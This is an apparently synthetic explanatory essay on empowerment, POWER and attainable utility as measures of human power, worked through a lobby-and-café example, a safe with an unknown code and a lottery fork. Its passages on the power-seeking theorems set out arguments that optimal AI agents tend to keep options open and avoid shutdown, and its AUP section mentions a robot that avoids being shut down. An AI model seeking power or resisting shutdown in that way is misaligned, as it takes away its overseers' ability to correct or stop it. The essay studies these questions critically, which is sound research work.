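# The ideal chooser in measures of human power: empowerment, POWER and attainable utility

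## What do the three measures compute, and who is assumed to do the choosing?

Empowerment, POWER and attainable utility are formal measures of what an agent could bring about from its current situation. An agent is anything that acts and gets information back, such as an animal, a robot, a person or a program. Empowerment comes from research on robots and artificial life, while POWER (capitalized to distinguish it from the ordinary word) and attainable utility come from AI safety. All three measure what an agent could do, whether or not it does it, so a rich person who hoards money scores as high as one who spends it freely.

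Safety researchers took an interest in such measures because goals are hard to write down, and a machine that pursues a slightly wrong description of what people want can do a lot of damage. A machine might do less damage if it instead left people able to get whatever they turn out to want, but its designers would have to define "able to get" precisely enough for a computer.

All three measures score a situation by what would happen if the agent knew how its environment works and made the best use of its options without error. This imaginary agent is the ideal chooser. Real people lack knowledge, overlook things and make mistakes, so part of a person's score may reflect what the ideal chooser could do but the person could not.

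### A building with three rooms

A small example illustrates most of the definitions. A visitor stands in a lobby. She can wait there, take the one door to the library, or take either of two doors to the café. The doors lock behind her, so she stays in whichever room she enters.

This is a complete Markov decision process (MDP), the standard way to model an environment. It has states (lobby, library, café), actions (waiting and the three doors), and probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. In this building every probability is 0 or 1, so the world is deterministic. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probabilities of its actions. "Always wait" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin, and on heads take the library door".

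A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. For a visitor who wants coffee, the reward is 1 for each time step in the café and 0 elsewhere. Since the process never ends, modellers multiply rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, staying in the café forever gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Starting from the lobby gives 9, because getting to the café takes one step. The optimal value of a state, $V^*_R(s)$, is the highest discounted total that any policy achieves from that state. The Q-value, $Q_R(s,a)$, is the discounted total for someone who takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on.

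Empowerment also needs a little information theory. Entropy, $H$, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable when somebody learns another:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S|A)$$

Suppose the visitor picks each of her four actions with probability 1/4. She then ends up in the lobby with probability 1/4, the library with 1/4 and the café with 1/2, so an onlooker has 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the room. Learning her action removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between action and room is 1.5 bits. Now suppose a faulty mechanism sends her to a random room whatever she does. The room is harder to predict than before, but her action carries no information about it, so the mutual information is zero.

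### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. The survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, opens with a corkscrew: most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle in sight. The idea is that organisms might do well to prefer states that keep them prepared, without working out what each state will be good for. Empowerment puts a number on this preparedness. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it can later observe, meaning the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities achieves:

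$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t; S_{t+1})$$

Here $S$ is what the agent's sensors register, so an effect that the agent cannot perceive adds nothing.

In the lobby, equal probabilities gave 1.5 bits. This is below the maximum because the café has two doors, which makes it twice as likely as either of the other rooms. If the probabilities are instead 1/3 for waiting, 1/3 for the library door and 1/6 for each café door, the three rooms become equally likely and the mutual information reaches its maximum of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

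The same thing happens in any deterministic world. The action determines the outcome, so $H(S|A)$ is zero and only $H(S)$ is left to maximise. $H(S)$ is highest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. The second café door adds no distinguishable outcome, so it doesn't raise empowerment. Inside the locked café only one outcome is left, so empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0.

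For longer horizons, researchers treat a sequence of n actions as a single action. The first demonstration, as Salge and colleagues describe it, was a maze in which an agent could step in four directions or stand still. That gives 5ⁿ sequences, and the empowerment of a cell is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach from it in n steps. When actions have random effects, counting reachable cells is not enough, and a standard procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, iteratively approximates the best distribution over action sequences.

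Most of these calculations are "open-loop", meaning that the agent picks the whole sequence of actions in advance and observes nothing until the end. In this one respect they limit the ideal chooser, since an agent that can react along the way may do better. The survey cites an example by Capdepuy in which feedback raises the score.

### POWER

Empowerment contains no goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted a measure that does, and they started from a view in philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value $V^*_R(s)$ captures how well an agent can achieve the goal $R$ from state $s$. Average that over many goals, tidy it up, and the result is POWER:

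$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right)\right]$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it already occupies. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without bound as γ approaches 1.

The POWER calculation for the lobby draws a reward for each of the three rooms at random between 0 and 1. The ideal chooser looks at the three numbers, goes to the room with the highest and stays there. The highest of three such draws is 3/4 on average, so the lobby has a POWER of 3/4 at any discount factor. Inside the café only one draw counts, so POWER there is the average of a single draw, 1/2.

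The maximum over policies in $V^*$ sits inside the average over goals, so the chooser learns each goal and finds the best policy for it before the averaging happens. If the visitor had to commit to a policy before she knew her goal, the lobby would be worth only 1/2, the same as the locked café, because every room has an expected reward of 1/2. The lobby's whole advantage therefore comes from assuming that the chooser learns the goal and then plans perfectly. For a person, the first assumption is often harmless, since people frequently know what they want, but perfect planning is harder to justify.

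Turner and colleagues point out that POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. If only the café ever carries a reward, the locked café has the highest POWER. They still prefer their measure to empowerment, partly because empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon. They show a state whose n-step empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never settles on one value as n grows.

Empowerment and POWER can increase by different amounts even when they rank states in the same order. Adding six more rooms to the building, each one step from the lobby, doubles empowerment from 1.58 to 3.17 bits but raises POWER, under the same random goals, only from 0.75 to 0.9. A tenth room would add another distinguishable outcome, but it would seldom be much better than the best of the first nine, so it would raise POWER only slightly.

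### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility is another name for the optimal value, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), equates the two. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) puts this value to a new use, penalising an AI for actions that change how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals.

The case for it, as Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, present it, begins with a robot in a factory. Its designers give it a slightly wrong reward function. If the robot goes to the wrong place, they correct the function and nobody minds. If it breaks expensive equipment first, the correction comes too late. The robot should therefore preserve its ability to serve the right goal, even though nobody has yet told it what the right goal is. AUP approximates this by having it preserve its ability to serve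 other goals, which can be random ones:

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The AI maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how cautious the AI is. A scaling term keeps the penalty comparable across situations.

Suppose a cleaning robot is in the lobby, with γ = 0.9 and two auxiliary goals, being in the library and being in the café. If it waits one step, it can still reach either room a step later, and each Q-value is 8.1. If it enters the library and the door locks, the library value rises to 9 and the café value drops to 0. The penalty is the sum of the sizes of the two changes, 0.9 + 8.1 = 9. If the door opens from the inside, the café value falls only to 7.29, and the penalty is 1.71.

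The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the robot's ability to pursue goals. A robot that avoids being shut down becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, with 30 random auxiliary goals by default. The full version got the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary learner failed in three. Their planning agents looked nine steps ahead with perfect models of the world. In one gridworld, a person paces back and forth across the AI's path, and the AI can knock them out of the world by bumping into them. The AUP agent avoids this because a collision would change what the agent itself could achieve under its random goals. The penalty has no term for what the person could do.

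AUP is an odd measure of human power because every value in it belongs to the AI, whose ability stands in for people's. The hope is that what reduces the AI's ability also reduces people's, since a broken vase spoils anyone's plan that involves it. The experiments give this some support, as few as five random goals being enough to produce careful behaviour. The AI's ability is a poor substitute where the AI and the person differ. If the cleaning robot has a key that the visitor lacks and the library door locks behind them both, the robot's penalty is still 1.71, while the visitor is stuck.

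*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still presents AUP in terms of optimal Q-values, which assume an ideal chooser, and then moves to more general scoring functions.

### A scoring device and a planner

Empowerment and POWER make different assumptions, although these are easy to mistake for the same assumption in different notation. The difference affects which objections apply to each measure.

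Empowerment measures how much information the channel from actions to outcomes could carry, much as an engineer rates a telephone line by how much the best possible code could send through it. The engineer's rating is not a forecast of what callers will say. Similarly, the distribution that gave the lobby its 1.58 bits has the visitor waiting a third of the time, but it is neither a recommendation nor a prediction that she will. Salge and colleagues state that the maximising distribution differs from the one an empowerment-driven agent would act on. Such an agent computes the empowerment of the states it could move to, then heads for one with a high score.

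The calculation requires that the agent could act in any way, whatever its habits or preferences. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call this the free choice assumption. They borrow an example from Polani, in which a footballer with the ball has great potential control over where it goes next, but in front of an open goal the wish to score leaves only one option. The player's empowerment is high if it is calculated from everything the player might do, but close to zero if it is calculated from what the player will do. In their own toy maze, an agent that reliably goes for the cheese has an "actual" empowerment of zero.

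The second way of counting seems clearly worse as a measure of power, because a striker does not lose power by wanting to score, and a person with settled tastes is not helpless. So it is reasonable to assume free choice, for people as much as for robots. The problem is that the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes normally describe the world as it is. (Wilson and colleagues use the term "subjective empowerment" when the probabilities describe the agent's beliefs instead.) The visitor's empowerment is therefore still 1.58 bits after the signs are taken off the doors.

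POWER averages over goals, and for each goal it uses the policy that an optimal agent with that goal would follow. It therefore assumes a planner who is perfectly competent at pursuing every goal. The original paper also defines a variant, suboptimal POWER, that uses the policies an agent would actually follow. AUP makes the same assumption as standard POWER, with the AI as the planner.

### What the chooser gets for free

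| | Empowerment | POWER | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what actions do | The true probabilities | The true probabilities | The AI's model, or values it has learned |
| Awareness of every action | Every action or sequence is available | Every policy is available | Every action of the AI is available |
| Computation | No cost for finding the best distribution | No cost for finding the best policy, for every goal | Ideally none, in practice whatever the AI can manage |
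| Execution | The agent performs the action it picks | The agent performs the action it picks | The AI performs the action it picks |
| How others will act | Part of the probabilities | Part of the probabilities | Part of the AI's model or learned values |

Knowing the dynamics includes knowing one's current state. Suppose two doors, one to the library and one to the café, swap destinations at random each morning. Someone who does not know today's arrangement has an empowerment of 0, because her choice of door carries no information about which room she will enter. If she knows the arrangement, her empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues show more generally that empowerment averaged over known states is never lower than empowerment for an agent that cannot tell the states apart. Empowerment is usually computed separately for each state, which assumes that the chooser knows the state.

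These measures leave out the computation needed to choose well, which can be substantial. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 95 trillion sequences of twenty. An MDP with 100 states and four actions has around 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies. Good algorithms can find the best policy without listing them all, but people don't run such algorithms when they make everyday decisions.

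Whether the measures assume error-free execution depends partly on how the modeller describes the environment. If the visitor's hand slips on one door handle in ten, the modeller can include the slips in the transition probabilities, and both empowerment and POWER will fall accordingly. But the modeller has to think of including them and find out how often they happen.

A single-agent MDP can represent other people only through its transition probabilities. If the visitor needs a librarian to open a door, the model includes a fixed chance that the librarian will come, and the ideal chooser knows that chance.

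Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* models the other players explicitly. Each player has a randomly drawn goal and a strategy. With all strategies held fixed, a player's POWER is the average reward they would earn by responding as well as possible to everyone else. The definition therefore assumes that the human knows the other players' strategies and responds to them perfectly. The strategy a player would actually have used does not affect their own POWER.

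In competitive games, this means the players' POWER can add up to more than the total payoff. Suppose two beginners play chess, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A perfect player would beat either of them, so each has a POWER of about 1. Together they have about 2, although the results always add up to 0. Stavrianos proves that in constant-sum games the total exceeds the constant unless everybody is already playing a best response (a Nash equilibrium). If one beginner takes lessons, that player's POWER stays the same and the opponent's falls.

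*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a friendlier example with the same structure. A group of people are ordering pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so deferential that if anyone suggested something else, the rest would go along with it. Under the definition, each of them has absolute power over the pizza, given how the others are disposed to act, whether or not anyone realises it.

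Another version of POWER covers a human who shares a world with an AI that learns much faster. The human first learns the best policy for each goal while the AI moves at random. The modeller then freezes those policies and lets the AI learn its own best policies against them. The human's POWER is the average value the frozen policies earn once the AI acts on what it has learned. So the human chooses ideally only for a world where the AI moves at random, while the AI is an ideal chooser who knows exactly what the human will do. Training them in turn avoids a problem that arises if both play optimally against each other: there could be several equilibria, and POWER would then have no single value.

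### Optimality as a yardstick and as a forecast

So far, optimality has served as a benchmark, the best that anyone could do from a given state, whether or not anyone actually does it. The paper that introduced POWER also used optimality to predict how capable AI systems will behave, and most of the controversy concerns this second use.

Turner and colleagues argue from symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the right offers a counterpart to everything it could do on the left, plus further options. Take any goal that makes it best to go left. If the rewards of the left-hand states are swapped with those of their counterparts, it becomes best to go right. So among all the rearranged versions of a goal, at least as many favour right as left. They conclude that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and, in many environments, to avoid shutdown. They concede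 that learned policies are rarely optimal. In a 2022 sequel, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the optimality requirement and showed that it is enough for a decision procedure to be retargetable. This means, roughly, that changing its goal or settings can redirect its choices to the other options, as the reward swap does. Many imperfect procedures have this property.

How much the theorems imply about real AI systems is disputed. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems concern goals such as keeping options open, whereas the worry was about systems that would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. He also objects that the proofs treat designers as if they exercised no judgement. Showing that a good reward function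 has many bad rearrangements does not show that anyone will pick one. These seem fair objections to using the theorems as a forecast, though other evidence could still support that forecast.

Tarsney is more sympathetic. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to prefer an option that makes a strictly larger set of prospects available. But he also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict such an agent's choices. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and draws evenly from the other nine. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome is certain to avoid it with the first option, but has an 11/12 chance with the second. An agent that only wants one outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it with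 the first option and a 1/4 chance with the second. Tarsney concludes that the forecast works best for agents with a real chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is useful for almost any goal.

Thorstad's objections are about what AI systems will want, so they don't undermine POWER as a measure. The visitor has more POWER in the lobby than in the café whether or not any AI system seeks it. Tarsney's ten outcomes pose more of a problem, because two people in the same position can reasonably disagree about which option leaves them with more power. Whoever computes POWER for them has to settle that disagreement by choosing a distribution of goals.

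### From agents to people

The three measures were developed for purposes other than measuring human power. Empowerment was meant to explain what organisms prefer and to give robots something to do when they have no task. POWER was part of an argument about AI systems, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) is about the AI's own abilities. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues made one of the first suggestions for using empowerment in AI safety, which was to keep the machine's own empowerment low.

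The idea of applying the measure to people took shape in a 2017 paper by Salge and Polani, who proposed empowerment as a replacement for Asimov's three laws of robotics. Turner and colleagues cite this paper, along with work on computer-game companions and assistive AI, as evidence that a machine behaves helpfully when it maximises a human's empowerment. They contrast this with a game study in which an agent that minimised the human's empowerment became an adversary.

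When a robot scores the visitor's empowerment instead of its own, the model in the formula may also differ from what the chooser knows. A robot that scores its own empowerment uses the same model of the world to compute the score and to plan its actions. If it has never learned that a door leads to the café, the café is missing from both the score and the plan. A robot that scores the visitor's empowerment combines her actions with its own model. If it knows which doors lead to the café, it counts the café among her options whether or not she knows where they go.

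## How far can the measures overstate what a person can achieve?

Suppose the visitor finds a safe in the lobby. Only one of 10,000 possible codes opens it, and she doesn't know which. She can try one code, and only now. After that, the safe stays open or shut permanently.

### One try at the safe

The visitor's empowerment in front of the safe is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, because the world is deterministic and has two distinguishable outcomes, open and shut. The distribution that gives this maximum assigns probability one half to the correct code and one half to the wrong codes combined. A light switch also has two outcomes and scores 1 bit, so by this measure she has as much control over the safe as over the lights.

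In reality she would have to guess. If she picks every code with equal probability, the safe opens with probability 0.0001. Her code determines the outcome, so the mutual information between the two is just the entropy of that very lopsided outcome:

$$I = 0.0001\,\log_2 10{,}000 + 0.9999\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.9999} \approx 0.0015 \text{ bits}$$

Empowerment is about 680 times as high as 0.0015 bits, and even the lower figure overstates what the visitor can achieve. It measures what an onlooker who knows the code would learn by seeing which code she types. She can only decide on purpose whether to guess or leave the safe alone, and even the best mix of those two plans carries only about 0.00005 bits.

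The light switch has no such gap, since someone who sets it at random still produces the full bit. The safe differs because it has many inputs. *Achieving near-Capacity on Large Discrete Memoryless Channels with Uniform Distributed Selected Input* (2010), a paper on radio transmission, reports that a channel with only two inputs loses little capacity if the sender uses both equally often. For channels with many inputs, it proposes selecting a smaller set and using those equally often. For the safe, that set could be the right code and any one wrong code. Using each half the time gives exactly 1 bit, but nobody can select that pair without knowing the code.

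Attainable utility can overstate the visitor's prospects even more, depending on the goal. If the goal is to open the safe, with a reward of 1 for success, the attainable utility is 1 but her actual expected reward is 0.0001. There is no error if the goal is to keep the safe shut, because she can leave it alone.

At first, POWER looks much more accurate. Suppose the rewards of the two lasting outcomes are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Someone who knows the code always gets the better outcome, which is worth 2/3 on average. The visitor also gets the better outcome when she prefers the safe shut, but when she prefers it open, she nearly always gets the worse one, worth 1/3 on average. Overall she gets almost exactly 1/2, so POWER is only a third too high.

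But someone locked in the café with no choices left also has a POWER of 1/2, so the fair comparison is how much the safe adds to that baseline. It adds 1/6 for someone who knows the code and 1/60,000 for the visitor, again a factor of 10,000. POWER has the same problem as attainable utility here, but the baseline makes it harder to see.

### More time to search

All of this depends on the single try. Suppose instead that the visitor can enter one code per time step for as long as she likes. If she works through the codes in order, she is certain to open the safe within 10,000 steps, while the ideal chooser opens it on the first. The value she achieves, as a fraction of the ideal, is then

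$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\gamma^{k-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^N}{N(1-\gamma)}, \qquad N = 10{,}000$$

Someone who has to try a safe's 10,000 combinations one by one gets 1% of the value an ideal chooser would get at γ = 0.99, 63% at γ = 0.9999 and 95% at γ = 0.99999. The gap shrinks as the modeller assumes she is more patient. The gap in empowerment also shrinks as she is allowed more tries. With 5,000 tries she has an even chance of opening the safe if she wants to, which is worth 0.32 bits, and with 10,000 she can choose whether it ends up open or shut, which is worth the full bit.

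At ten seconds a try, the whole search takes 28 hours. That is fast enough for a burglar who has all weekend, but too slow for an owner who needs her passport within the hour. If the code had four more digits, the search would take 32 years, but the ideal chooser would still open the safe at once.

How long a search takes also depends on what the searcher learns from a failure. Computer scientists study this with a toy problem called the combination lock, which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces back at least to Koenig and Simmons. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a learner must choose the good one of two actions at each of H steps. A bad action ends the attempt, and the only reward comes at the end. With 20 steps, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. A learner who notices where each attempt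 failed succeeds by the 21st attempt at the latest, because every failure reveals the right action at one more step. More generally, the 2023 text shows that with well-designed exploration, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The visitor's safe is a lock of this kind with four steps and ten actions at each. If the dial clicked on every correct digit, she would need at most 40 turns. Without the clicks, she may have to try all 10,000 codes, whatever method she uses. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) prove a general result of this sort in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, for environments whose state the learner cannot see directly. For any learning method, there is an environment with K actions at each of H steps in which the method needs on the order of Kᴴ attempts before it reliably finds a nearly optimal policy.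 The environments in the proof have only 2H states, but they are hard because they give almost no feedback along the way.

The standard measures don't account for any of this. They give the same score to the safe that clicks and the safe that doesn't, because the ideal chooser doesn't need to search.

### The lottery ticket

Turner and colleagues raised this problem in an appendix to their paper introducing POWER. They observe that some policy has the reader pick the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say the reader has the ability to win. They then construct an environment in which this kind of error changes which of two options looks better.

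An agent starts at a fork with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, a number with ten billion zeros. Half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that experiments at random soon learns how to reach the first, second and fifth states, but will practically never find the third or fourth.

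Turner and colleagues compare three stages of learning, using suboptimal POWER, which scores the agent's real policies. At first the agent knows nothing and acts at random, so it gets the average reward. Later it can pick the best of the three final states it knows how to reach. If it somehow learned everything, it could pick the best of five. When rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n draws averages n/(n+1). This gives the following figures for a patient agent (γ close to 1):

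| | At the fork | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cannot find the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Optimal | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

At the fork, the ideal figure is only about 11% too high for the agent that cannot find the rare actions, but standard POWER ranks the two branches in the wrong order for it. Standard POWER is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. The agent does better on the left, 2/3 to 1/2, because on the right it can reach only one final state, whatever it wants. Anyone who used standard POWER to choose a branch for the agent would therefore choose the worse one.

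The same error is larger with empowerment, which is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, on the right and 1 bit on the left. For the agent that cannot find the rare actions, the left does provide 1 bit, but the right provides 0 bits.

The absurd number of actions makes the point vivid, but the reversal doesn't depend on it. Suppose the agent has found each of the two rare actions with probability p, independently. On the right it can then choose among one, two or three final states, depending on its luck, and its expected POWER there is

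$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{2} + \frac{2\cdot 2p(1-p)}{3} + \frac{3p^2}{4} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{12}$$

This reaches 2/3, the figure for the left, at p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. An agent with a 50% chance of knowing each action is therefore still better off on the left. A capable person could be in this position if she had just moved to a new town and knew about half of what it offers.

### Why the ideal figure is an upper bound

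In these examples the measures always erred upwards, and they had to. For any goal R, the optimal value is the maximum over all policies. The policy a person really follows, π, is one of them, so

$$V^{\pi}_R(s) \le \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}_R(s) = V^*_R(s)$$

For each goal, an ideal chooser achieves at least as much as the person does, so POWER, which averages over goals, is at least as high as the person's own average for the same goals. Empowerment is likewise at least as high as the value given by the person's own distribution of actions, because it is the maximum over all such distributions.

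A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If even an ideal chooser can't get out of the café, the visitor can't either. A high score shows only that some policy would work.

The bound depends on the model including everything the person can do. The visitor may do better than her score if she can phone a locksmith and the modeller left that option out. She may also do better than an open-loop empowerment score if she can watch what happens and adapt.

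A result about a different measure, individual power, shows how much the assumption of rationality matters. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define individual power by taking a list of possible goals, adding up how likely a modelled human is to attain each, and converting the total to bits. They prove that if each outcome counts as one goal and the human is fully rational, individual power (in its simplest form) is at least as high as empowerment. They add that this no longer holds once the model allows for limited rationality. In the safe example, a person who knows the code attains either goal, open or shut, with certainty, so her individual power is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, the same as her empowerment. The visitor attains "shut" with certainty but "open" with probability 0.0001, so her individual power is log₂ 1.0001, or about 0.00014 bits,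 although her empowerment is still 1 bit.

The upper bound also applies only to the level of a person's power, but many uses of these measures depend on changes in that level. Suppose the visitor does know the code, and a robot resets it without telling her. Before the reset she could open the safe whenever she wanted, and afterwards she has one chance in 10,000. The ideal chooser knows both codes, so attainable utility, POWER and empowerment do not change. If somebody then tells her the new code, she can open the safe whenever she wants again, but all three measures still stay the same.

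### When rankings survive

Overstated scores do little harm when they still rank situations correctly, as they sometimes do. For example, if a person achieves 60% of the ideal figure in every state, then a state with a higher ideal figure is also better for the person. The ranking is correct even if nobody knows the fraction, as long as it is the same in every state.

If the fraction varies, the order can change. Say that state B has a higher ideal score than state A, and that a person achieves the fraction $f_A$ of the ideal in A and $f_B$ in B. The ranking reverses when

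$$\frac{f_B}{f_A} < \frac{\text{ideal score of } A}{\text{ideal score of } B}$$

At Turner and colleagues' fork, A is the left, with an ideal score of 2/3, and B is the right, with an ideal score of 3/4, so the ratio of A's score to B's is 8/9. The agent that cannot find the rare actions achieves the full ideal score on the left but only two thirds of it on the right. Because 2/3 is less than 8/9, the ranking reverses, and the left ranks higher for this agent.

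By the same reasoning, if people achieve at least 80% of the ideal in every state, a state that scores more than 25% higher than another is better for them. The lobby and the locked café, at 3/4 and 1/2, meet this condition. Anyone who does better than chance in the lobby is better off there than in the café. When scores are closer, the ranking may not hold for real people, and with uniform rewards many scores are close because they all lie between 1/2 and 1.

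People probably don't achieve the same fraction of the ideal in every state, because they know some places and tasks much better than others. They get close to the ideal in familiar situations and fall well short in strange ones. A state with many unfamiliar options would probably have both a high ideal score and a large shortfall.

Uneven shortfalls can also arise when people know what every option requires but give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Kleinberg and Oren (2014) study such people in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*. In one example, a student must complete two small projects during a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with two. Passing the course is worth 16 units. The best plan is to do the projects in different weeks, which takes 9 units of effort in total and leaves a net gain of 7.

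The student counts everything in the future at half its value, so each week waiting looks better than starting. She arrives at the last week with both projects still to do, compares 9 units of immediate effort with a reward she now values at 8, and drops out, having already spent 2 units of effort for nothing. If the teacher requires the first project by the end of the second week, she does one project in each of the last two weeks and gains the full 7.

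An ideal chooser gains 7 with or without the deadline, so attainable utility is the same in both cases. If the deadline came with a small fee at the start of the course, attainable utility would be higher without the deadline. The student would still be much better off with the deadline, because she would lose 2 without it.

### No bound for every environment

There is no minimum share of the ideal that people always achieve, so such a share cannot be used to correct the measures. If the right-hand branch of the fork has n hard-to-find final states instead of two, an agent that cannot find them still has a POWER of 1/2 and an empowerment of 0. As n increases, the ideal chooser's empowerment, log₂(n+1), grows without limit, and its POWER, (n+1)/(n+2), approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can never exceed the average value of the highest reward, which limits the absolute size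 of its error. With uniform rewards, though, this upper limit is 1 and someone with no choices scores 1/2, so the error can cover nearly the whole range between them.

The measures can still overstate what people can achieve when people know their environment perfectly. Kleinberg and Oren describe a task that a person can finish today at a cost of 1 or put off until tomorrow for free, but whose cost rises by a constant factor each day. Suppose it rises by half each day, and the person again counts future costs at 50%. Tomorrow's cost of 1.5 feels like 0.75, so she waits, and the next day she reasons in the same way. Her final cost is 58 if the deadline is ten days off, and more than 3,300 if it is twenty days off. The ideal chooser's cost is 1 in both cases, so the ratio between the two costs grows exponentially with the number of days.

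Kleinberg and Oren also prove that present bias causes exponentially large losses only in tasks that contain a long chain of opportunities to procrastinate. If we know that a task has no such chain, we can rule out losses of that size from present bias, but we would need separate arguments for ignorance, slips and overlooked options.

The most extreme example comes from a talk by Turner, who uses the name TurnTrout online. He imagines that a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. He says your average optimal value is probably still high, because human brains are not secure systems and some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate everyone watching. Whatever your goal, the optimal policy would begin with those twitches and then pursue the goal. Whether any such movements exist is a guess, but if they do, the measure counts them among your options and rates you as fairly powerful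 despite the soldiers.

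## Does an option count as power if the person does not know how to take it?

Calling these scores overstatements assumes that the visitor does not really have an option she cannot find. That assumption is disputable, because she could type the right code, and the only obstacle is that she does not know which one it is.

Turner and colleagues take the definition behind POWER, "the ability to achieve a range of goals", from the philosopher Faridun Sattarov. The definition doesn't specify whether "ability" is causal or epistemic. In the causal sense, a person is able to do something if some action open to her would bring it about. In the epistemic sense, she must also know which action that is. The visitor can open the safe only in the causal sense, but the optimal value counts this ability in full.

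### Philosophers on power and knowledge

Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), distinguishes abilities that come with the needed knowledge from abilities that don't. He argues that people ask about power for practical, moral and evaluative reasons, and that the right concept of power depends on the reason. Suppose somebody is suffocating inside the safe and the visitor has one try at the code. A judge deciding whether to blame her for failing to open it will care about what she knew, because the fact that one of the 10,000 codes would have worked doesn't justify blaming her.

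Morriss also separates ability from what he calls ableness. A pianist in a room without a piano keeps her ability to play but lacks the ableness, which covers only what she can do in her present situation. Keith Dowding, a political theorist, considers this distinction important for measuring what people can achieve. Empowerment, POWER and attainable utility are all closer to ableness, because they are calculated for a particular state. The visitor in the locked café is still able to walk through doors, but that ability doesn't raise her score. The measures therefore account for a missing opportunity but not for missing knowledge.

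Alvin Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972) connects power with getting what one wants. But someone who wants rain on a rainy day gets it without having any power over the weather. Roughly, Goldman's view is that a person has power over an issue if it would turn out whichever way she wanted. The visitor fails this test because if she wanted the safe open, she would almost certainly type a wrong code.

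Goldman's test has no separate condition about knowledge. Ignorance matters because it affects what would happen if the person wanted something. Suppose the visitor has a butler who knows the code and opens the safe whenever she would like it open. She passes the test even though she doesn't know how to open the safe herself. This seems to me to fit ordinary usage, since powerful people often leave the details to others.

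Richard Arneson's 1989 paper *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* addresses differences between choosers. He pictures a life as a tree of choices. Two people have equivalent trees if the best path through each offers the same expected welfare, the second-best paths match too, and so on down. But people with equivalent trees can differ in how aware they are of their options, how sensibly they choose among them and how well they stick to a choice. Arneson therefore requires options to be "effectively" equivalent. One way to meet this requirement is to give the worse chooser options that are just enough better to make up the difference.

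Attainable utility measures only the value of the best path, so it misses all the differences between people that led Arneson to add the word "effectively". He still counts equal trees as effectively equivalent if people are responsible for choosing badly, but that exception is about fairness and is irrelevant to a measure of power. If the visitor threw away a note with the code on it, she may deserve no sympathy, but she still can't open the safe.

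Amartya Sen judges how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. In the usual example, two people have the same bicycle but different capabilities, because only one of them can ride it. Dowding argues that capabilities reduce to the power of individuals. Heitzig and Potham took the idea for their measure, individual power, from Sen.

### Having a winning strategy and knowing which one it is

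Computer scientists had the same problem when they tried to define precisely what agents can bring about. Many of them use alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), in which a group can achieve a result if it has a strategy that guarantees it whatever everyone else does. In the simplest version, a strategy gives an action for each state, as a policy does. The original logic assumes that agents always know which state they are in. Researchers later added knowledge to the logic but kept the old notion of a strategy, which produced odd results.

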